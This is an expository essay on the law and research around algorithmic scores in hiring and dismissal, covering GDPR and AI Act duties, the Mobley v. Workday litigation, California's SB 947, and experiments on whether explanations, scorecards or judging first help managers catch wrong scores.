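This is a duty to stand behind a decision, and explaining the ranking would not fulfil it. But Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors reasonably use survival rates to advise individual patients, and managers judge people partly by comparing them with others they have known. Her argument is more convincing as a demand that somebody consider what the statistics leave out.

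### Human reasons are often opaque too

One objection to a duty to explain models is that human decisions can be just as opaque. Matthias notes that nobody can look into other people's heads, so people use examinations and psychological tests to find out what others know and believe. Researchers test neural networks in much the same way. People also do not always report their own reasons accurately. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants followed recommendations that they said had not been important to them. If employers do not have to reveal what went on in a manager's mind, it seems inconsistent to require them to reveal what went on inside a model.

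The objection is right that employees cannot expect a complete account of what caused a decision, but they can still ask for a justification. If the manager tells Leila that she completed only six cases a month, she can show that this is false, and the manager can change the decision. If this were true and serious enough to justify dismissal, she would have a proper answer even if the manager could not remember exactly how they reached the decision.

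The same standard can apply to a model. The company does not have to show Leila the model's weights, but it should give her a reason she can check and that would justify the dismissal. Her rank is not such a reason. In Ruth's case, the company might say that her results had fallen and that most employees with a similar fall had not recovered. She could dispute this or explain how her case was different.

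A good justification can still hide a bad motive. A manager who resents Leila for taking parental leave could dismiss her for a minor fault they would overlook in anyone else. Comparing many decisions might reveal this even if one conversation does not. In this respect a model can be less opaque than a manager, because researchers can test it on altered pairs of files, as they have done with résumés.

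Explanations also may not make people feel fairly treated. Cheng cites a 2020 study by Newman, Fast and Harmon, who found that telling people which factors an algorithm used did not make HR decisions seem fairer. People preferred meaningful human involvement. Employers may still have a duty to explain, since people can be owed an explanation that does not satisfy them. But Leila may reasonably want to talk to somebody who can change the decision, even after the company has told her how the system calculated her score.

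## Who is legally answerable: the manager, the employer or the vendor?

If Leila went to court over her dismissal, she would normally sue the company, not the manager who signed the letter. Employment law in the European Union and the United States places most duties on the employer, which is usually liable for what its managers do at work. It is less clear when she could also sue the vendor. In Europe this depends mostly on data protection law, and in the United States on discrimination law.

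### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

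Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exempt every employer whose manager makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this apparent exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

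The judges noted that, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. They held that if the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. If it were not, people could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not have the information.

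The case was about credit, but the GDPR's preamble also mentions online recruiting without human intervention. The result depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same hiring score could be a decision at one employer and advice at another. If the line manager in the example of the 200 résumés never opens the 198 files marked "not recommended", the score very probably counts as a decision. If managers regularly invite people from below the threshold, it probably doesn't. The court did not say what percentage would be enough.

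If a model is accurate, managers may have good reason to follow its score in most disagreements, but the more consistently they do so, the more likely the score is to count as an automated decision. The employer then needs one of the exceptions that permit such decisions. Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need an automated sift to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 200 applications, which one person could read in two days, would find it harder to argue that it needs one. Consent is seldom a safe alternative, since applicants can hardly refuse.

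Lawyers disagree more about whom the principle binds than about the principle itself. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, and Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. But many HR vendors differ from SCHUFA, which was a "controller", the party that the GDPR holds responsible, because it kept its own data on people and decided how to use them. A vendor that handles applicants' data only on the employer's instructions is a "processor", and the employer remains the controller.

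An employer using such a vendor would probably have to treat the score as its own automated decision, even if a manager signs every rejection. A vendor that also uses the applicants' data for its own purposes, such as training models for other customers, is closer to SCHUFA, because its use of the data matters more here than its label in the contract.

### Explanations and trade secrets

In February 2025 the same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The ruling interpreted the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

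Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. The cosine formula would therefore be useless as an explanation to the third applicant in the résumé example. It would help the applicant much more to learn that mentioning a particular qualification would have raised the score past the threshold.

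Companies can still claim trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. In Houston, by contrast, the judge left SAS's trade secrets protected and questioned the school district's use of scores that nobody could check.

This right to an explanation depends on Article 22. If a manager really made the decision and gave the score little weight, the applicant can request the personal data the employer holds, but this rule does not entitle them to an account of the model's logic. Employers therefore have a reason to say that a person made the decision.

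### When human review is only symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained how qualified the reviewers were. The court treated the closures as automated decisions and required Uber to explain them. It also required Ola to explain the scores that estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

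The rulings matter to other employers because Uber had to prove that the review was real, which a signature would not do. In the layoff example, the company would have to explain how a manager with one day and no information about the ranking could have judged 40 people. It would also have difficulty explaining why the manager needed a written reason to spare someone but not to dismiss them. A court would still need evidence from the particular workplace to decide whether reviewers with more time and information correct wrong scores.

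The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This last rule should make an override less risky for the manager in the blame calculation above.

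The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it doesn't help an office worker or a job applicant elsewhere. It also binds governments, not companies, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline cannot normally enforce it directly against a private platform.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems much as other laws do for machines or toys. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. One entry covers recruitment, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The next covers making decisions about promotion, dismissal and working conditions, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. These two entries cover most of the scores described so far.

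The Act divides duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", usually the employer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before putting the system into use.

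Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a manager makes on the basis of a score, so an employer could not avoid it by showing that a person decided.

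Employers and vendors were to meet these high-risk duties from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

Even a willing vendor may struggle to comply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers a vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model. The vendor must show that the whole tool meets the Act's requirements for data quality, documentation, accuracy and oversight. But the information it needs may belong to the company that made the language model, and even an open model can be too complex to explain.

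Punzi and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to turn the legal requirements into a checklist for such vendors. They warn that if the vendor lacks information, the employer may be unable to oversee the system properly, and the applicant suffers as a result. The checklist helps identify missing information, but it cannot make the model's owner supply it. Its practical value still needs testing.

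An employer can also take on a vendor's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company counts as a provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A manager who asks a chatbot to rank applicants could make the employer a provider.

### Discriminatory effects

Discrimination law still applies alongside the GDPR and the AI Act. In the EU, an employer may not apply an apparently neutral rule that puts women, older people or another protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the rule. This applies whether the employer wrote the rule itself or bought it from a vendor.

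Opacity can count against the employer. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women's average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The case was about pay supplements, but the reasoning fits a black-box score well, because an employer that cannot explain a disparity would have trouble proving that it is not discriminatory.

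American law has a similar concept called disparate impact. Suppose a model advances 60 of 100 male applicants and 36 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 per cent is evidence of an adverse effect. The employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refused to adopt an equally good method that would have excluded fewer women.

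An employer can be liable even if it did not mean to discriminate and did not know how the model worked. An employer that bought the model still needs evidence that the scores predict job performance, and the vendor may be the only one who has it. A contract can require the vendor to supply this evidence or share the cost of a lawsuit, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to sue the employer.

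In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as possible. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs still use the theory, as lawyers note in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, backed the applicant in the most important American case about hiring software but later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

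### The vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of a recruiting software product instead of the employers that use it. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's software, and that every one of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

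Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the discrimination statutes did not apply to it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work.

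Not every software company is an agent under this test. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the employer alone has made the selection. A company whose e-mail program delivers the rejections has no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others, according to Mobley.

Lin also imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not intentionally discriminated. If the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, although the employers might still be liable for the tool's effect. This responsibility gap would differ from the one Matthias describes. The vendor could fully predict the machine's behaviour and would escape liability only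 because the law did not cover vendors.

The judge dismissed two other theories. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. He had also not given enough facts to suggest that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing about an unequal effect does not by itself show intent. The judge did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate, because at this stage of a lawsuit she assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

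The order also explains why a line manager faces less legal risk. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII, the main federal job discrimination act, or under the federal age discrimination act. Because Congress had exempted small employers, the court thought Congress could not have meant to make individual employees pay. The court also expected employers who had to pay damages to control their supervisors. Lin found that neither reason protected Workday, a large company that its customers do not control. Managers can still be personally liable in some situations. For example, federal courts allow claims against individuals for intentional race discrimination under an 1866 act.

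### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) addresses Workday's argument that it does not recommend anyone. One Workday tool compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that such a tool could play a part in a decision even if it never rejected anyone automatically.

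Workday had also objected that each employer used the results differently. Lin replied that the applicants shared one central question, whether the system put people over forty at a disadvantage before any employer looked at them. But the standard for this step is low, and meeting it only means that people receive a notice and may join. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined, which a court order confirmed in October 2026.

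Courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Workday argued in January 2026 that the law protects only existing employees from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts outside California agree, HR Dive reports. Judge Lin allowed the claims, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still remove the claim that most of the 15,000 joined.

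The state claims do not depend on this question. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including those by applicants from other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the applicants say Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Relying on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, Lin held that a vendor answers directly for its own part in hiring, so the applicants don't have to prove first that one of Workday's customers broke the law. Lin also let one woman argue that the software uses signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. Leila's complaint is similar, but her leave was parental.

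In September, the applicants asked the judge to let their other claims proceed as a class action. As Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports, they argued that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings:

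- Workday says the lawsuit concerns three separate features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- For the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, it says, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- The applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.
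- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday had to hand over do not include it.

The comparison of employers is limited evidence of bias. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so these results would be common even without a biased score. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, which requires data on age.

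The lack of evidence about individual scores is a more serious problem for applicants, who are badly placed to solve it. Someone who applies through a website cannot see which features the employer has switched on. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* think there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants do not know that employers use AI software.

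ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday as saying that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If a court accepts this, Workday may escape liability, but any employer whose hiring had an unlawful effect would find it much harder to blame the software. Workday also says that it tests its tools for bias and that they consider only job qualifications. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

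### California's law against dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other information such as personnel records or interviews. If that person finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision.

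The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. If a California employer dismissed Leila for her low score, this description could reveal the mistake about her leave. It would help Martin less, because he would have to notice that some of his records were missing.

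TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the reviewer must supply their own evidence, but National Law Review's more detailed account suggests that the data behind the output can be enough. A reviewer who checks only those data could overlook a mistake like the one in Leila's case.

The duty to corroborate the score also depends on the word "primarily". An employer may avoid it by calling the score one factor among several, which the employee will find hard to disprove. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The law does not cover hiring, evaluation or promotion, which were included in a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. Applicants in California therefore still depend on general discrimination law, as in the Workday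 case.

### Illinois, New York City and Colorado

An amendment to Illinois's human rights law, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. The employer has these duties even if a vendor built the model.

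New York City has enforced a narrower rule on hiring and promotion since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, as in the example of the male and female applicants. The rule does not require an audit for age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case. It also doesn't prohibit employers from using a tool with a poor result, although the published figures could help an applicant sue under other laws.

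The city's rule applies only if the score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether this is true, so they can avoid an audit by saying that their managers make the final decision. A state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's enforcement agency had found only one among the same companies.

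Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required both vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. It would also have let people who received an unfavourable decision demand the reasons, correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Pressure to rewrite it continued, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

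The table therefore leaves out Colorado. It gives the usual legal position in each jurisdiction, but a contract between employer and vendor may divide the final cost differently.

| Jurisdiction | Employer | Vendor | Individual manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: data protection | Automated decisions, including scores on which its managers draw strongly; explanations and safeguards | The same, if it decides for itself how to use people's data; otherwise mainly for following the employer's instructions and keeping the data secure | Normally nothing |
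| EU: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Competent oversight, information for workers, explanations | Design, documentation, accuracy, and features that make oversight possible | No separate duty; the employer must provide training and authority |
| EU: platform work, through national law | A human decision to close an account, written reasons and a review | No separate duty to the worker under the directive | Nothing personally; protection against punishment for an override |
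| EU: discrimination law | Unjustified disadvantage to a protected group, whoever built the model | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| United States: federal law | Intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects, whoever built the model | Its own part in selection as the employer's agent, under the 2024 Workday ruling; no final judgment yet | Not under Title VII or the age law in the western states; possibly for intentional race discrimination |
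| California | Discrimination; from 1 July 2027, also corroboration and notice when it relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Its own conduct as an agent under state discrimination law | Generally nothing for a discriminatory hiring or dismissal decision |
| Illinois | Discriminatory effects of AI, and notice that it uses AI | No separate duty under the AI rules | No separate duty under the AI rules |
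| New York City | Annual bias audit, published summary and notice to candidates | No separate duty under the audit rule | Nothing under the audit rule; possibly their own discriminatory conduct under the city's human rights law |

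## What helps a manager judge a score instead of just following it?

California's new law requires a person to corroborate some scores before a dismissal, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design systems that people can oversee. Neither rule specifies how an employer should get managers to notice a wrong score. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed remedies.

| Remedy | Tests with hiring tasks | Tests with other tasks |
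|---|---|---|
| Explaining the score | Little or no protection against wrong advice | Mixed results |
| Using a model that people can read | None of whether managers judge better | Comparisons of the models' accuracy |
| Judging before seeing the score | People felt better about their decisions | Fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong |
| Planting errors to test reviewers | Only in experiments, not in an employer's normal work | A few, for example with software |
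| Better contracts with vendors | None | None |

### How an explanation divides up a score

Suppose a model gives a typical applicant 40 points and an applicant called Nadia 64. Nadia differs from the typical applicant only in having more experience and holding a certificate. A feature-attribution method divides the 24-point difference among the model's inputs.

The method runs the model on mixtures of the two files. A typical file with Nadia's experience scores 50, and one with her certificate scores 46. The certificate is therefore worth 6 points on its own, but 14 once the file also contains her experience. Shapley values, a common method named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, take the average over every order in which one could add the inputs:

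| Order | Experience | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 50 − 40 = 10 | 64 − 50 = 14 |
| Certificate first | 64 − 46 = 18 | 46 − 40 = 6 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |

The manager sees "experience +14, certificate +10", which adds up to 24. Even ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates each input's average contribution across them.

The points in the explanation would add up to the score even if the score were wrong. If Nadia's certificate expired last year and the model's data doesn't show this, the explanation still includes 10 points for it. And if the model was trained on which applicants recruiters invited in the past, the 14 points show how her experience affected the prediction that she would be invited, not whether experienced people do the job better. A manager can still use the explanation to see that the certificate counted,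 and then check whether it is valid.

The points for each item also depend on whom Nadia is compared with. If the typical applicant already had the certificate, Nadia would get 18 points for her experience and none for the certificate, although her file and score would be the same.

Other explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin objects that if the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an imitation that always agrees with the original may use different inputs. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, it built a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score that used only those two could have produced the same pattern. An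 imitation of a hiring model could likewise use applicants' sex when the original uses gaps in employment. The effect on women might be just as bad, but an employer who relied on the imitation would examine the wrong input.

### What HR managers understood

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a copy of a dashboard that a vendor advertises. The dashboard ranked applicants without explaining the order, and put someone with an A grade first even though their skill match was much lower than that of the applicants ranked below.

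The managers rated this dashboard and judged five statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so random guessing would get about 1.7 of the five right. They then did the same for a version with one of three explanations. "Important features" listed the inputs that influenced the result, "What if?" described changes that would have altered it, and "Ranking criteria" described what the model generally ranks highly.

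The managers' average rating of the dashboard's helpfulness and trustworthiness rose with each of the three explanations. It went from 2.85 to 3.11 with the ranking criteria and rose by similar amounts with the other two. The increase was significant only among managers whose self-assessed AI literacy was medium or high. The table shows how many of the five statements the managers judged correctly before and after the explanation.

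| AI literacy | Important features | What if? | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

\* statistically significant change

Only one group understood significantly more with an explanation. These managers had started barely above guessing, well below the other managers with high AI literacy, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect that something was unusual about the group. Part of the gain may therefore be a return to normal, but probably not all of it, because their score with an explanation, 3.35, is the highest in the table.

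The ranking criteria seem to have made all three groups worse. A general description of the model may have led managers to answer "yes" or "no" when the screen did not contain the answer. But everyone saw the unexplained dashboard first and nobody saw it twice, so some managers may have just lost patience. Two of the declines, both among managers with low AI literacy, are also weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.03 can easily occur by chance among nine comparisons. The experiment tested how well managers read a screen, so it does not show whom they would have invited.

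### Explanations of wrong advice

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested decisions in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each checked 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria that half of the applicants met. Some participants got advice from a fictitious AI that was right three-quarters of the time.

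Three of the five experiments, with 791 students, tested explanations. Two used a heatmap that shaded words darker the more they had supposedly influenced the AI. The last used a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. The bars should have made some mistakes easy to spot, because an applicant with only green bars cannot be unsuitable. The table shows how often participants decided correctly.

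| | Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | Heatmap, no time limit | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Advice without explanation | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Advice with explanation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| With or without explanation, when the advice was right | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| With or without explanation, when the advice was wrong | 61% | 62% | 63% |

Explained advice never led to significantly better decisions than unexplained advice. In the experiment with a time limit, only the participants who received explained advice did significantly better than those without advice, but the participants who received unexplained advice were less than a point behind them. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points compared with no advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

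The bars also made people more confident when they should have been less confident. Participants who received wrong advice without an explanation were less confident in their decisions than those who received no advice, while those who received wrong advice with an explanation were more confident.

None of these three experiments tested full-time HR staff, although between a quarter and almost half of the students had some HR experience. In a separate experiment without explanations, HR employees followed wrong advice about as often as students did, so explanations may well fail with them too.

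No later hiring experiment seems to have shown that explanations protect people from wrong advice. Results from other fields are mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that showing people the system's confidence has helped in some cases but not others. It describes a more promising design in which the system offers several answers that very probably include the right one, and the person has to choose among them. This improved the combined accuracy of people and the system on certain tasks.

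### A scorecard that managers can read

Rudin's solution is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends interpretable models, which people can follow from input to output. One type is a scorecard that adds up a few whole numbers, as doctors have long used to estimate risks. An invented scorecard for a call-centre job might look like this:

| Item | Points |
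|---|---|
| At least 70 out of 100 in a sample of the work | 2 |
| At least 4 out of 5 in a structured interview | 2 |
| At least two years in a similar job | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of performing well after a year | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

An applicant who does well in the work sample but only moderately in the interview, and has never had a similar job, gets 2 points and a 50 per cent chance. Suppose the line manager learns that she volunteered for a crisis helpline for three years. If this counts as similar work, she has 3 points and a 73 per cent chance. The manager may be wrong to count it, but a colleague can see what the disagreement is about. With a black-box score, the manager would not know how much to add for the helpline, or whether the model had already counted it.

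Developers can have an algorithm choose the items and points from past records. It looks for the scorecard with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of items

where λ is the penalty for each extra item. With λ at 0.01, a scorecard with five items that is wrong 20 per cent of the time has a value of 0.25. One with eight items that is wrong 18 per cent of the time has a value of 0.26, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one.

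Short scorecards also give people fewer chances to make clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With five inputs, only 5 per cent will.

Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate than readable ones when the data already consist of meaningful facts, such as test results and years of experience. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped them find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. On records from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

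These examples don't settle the matter for hiring. Résumés and recorded interviews consist of text, sound and images, which somebody would first have to turn into meaningful facts. Rudin accepts that complex models brought large gains in image recognition, and that interpretable ones take more work and expertise to build. Cowgill's simple regression lost some of the complex model's benefit. An employer might reasonably accept that loss to get a model its managers can question, but it should know the size of the loss. Rudin suggests requiring sellers of black-box models to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

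Her evidence is also about models, not the people who use them. A scorecard lets managers see what is missing, but nobody seems to have tested whether they then reject more wrong scores. They might trust a scorecard too much because it looks simple. A readable model can also measure the wrong thing, as Tennessee's whole-school averages did for an art teacher.

### Judging before seeing the score

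In most systems the software gives its assessment first, and a person then confirms or changes it. At Jobindex, the Danish platform studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters who use the AI's recommendations see them before searching by hand. People tend to adjust too little from the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An employer can avoid this by having managers record their own judgement before they see the score.

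Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order of advice and judgement in two experiments with mock trials. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements and estimated whether each defendant was guilty. An invented AI agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgement.

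That is partly unavoidable, since nobody can follow advice they have not yet seen. Employers also need to know whether people stick to a correct judgement when a wrong score later contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, participants who had decided before seeing its advice followed it less and did better than those who saw the advice first, but they still sometimes followed it.

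Buçinca and colleagues call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these steps reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The steps were also most helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may be less helpful to the managers who most need them.

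There is evidence from hiring that people prefer to judge applicants themselves before seeing a ranking. In *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020), 122 participants completed five selection tasks. Some saw a ranking of the applicants before reading the files, some saw it afterwards, and some saw none. Those who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their belief in their own ability to select staff grew faster. Neither result shows that they chose better applicants.

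The main drawback is the time required. Screening software can process about one résumé a second, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), so it can finish 200 in less time than a careful manager spends on one. At four minutes per résumé, a manager could first judge a random 20 of the 200 in 80 minutes. This would at least show how often the manager and the model disagree.

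Judging first can also make people stick to their own opinion. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's predictions and learned that these were right 68 per cent of the time. They changed their minds in only a minority of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a manager who always accepts the score gets 800 right. A manager who reconsiders each of the 380 disagreements and gets 80 per cent of them right reaches 864. A manager who gets less than 63 per cent of them right does worse than one who always accepts the score.

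Recording managers' judgements before they see the score also lets the employer compare their accuracy with the model's, once it knows how the people it hired turned out. It can't do this if managers always see the score first. The evidence for having managers judge first is also stronger than the evidence for using an implicit-association test before résumé screening, as Wilson and colleagues tried.

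### The case against relying on human review

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, even when they can override a score or are given an explanation of it. The policies can then do harm, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm, trusting a reviewer to catch its mistakes. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

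Green wants the agency to justify the algorithm before using it, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of review works. He thinks the public should then be able to examine the plan and reject it. He considers it promising to have people make their own judgment before seeing the score, but would not rely on this without such evidence.

Some researchers draw a less pessimistic conclusion from the same literature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls the results mixed and asks under what conditions review works. Agudo and colleagues mention several conditions, including enough skill, motivation and time, an understanding of the system, and the ability to disagree with it. An employer can change some of these, for example by giving each reviewer fewer cases. Green himself told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, as the Ford School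 (2025) reports.

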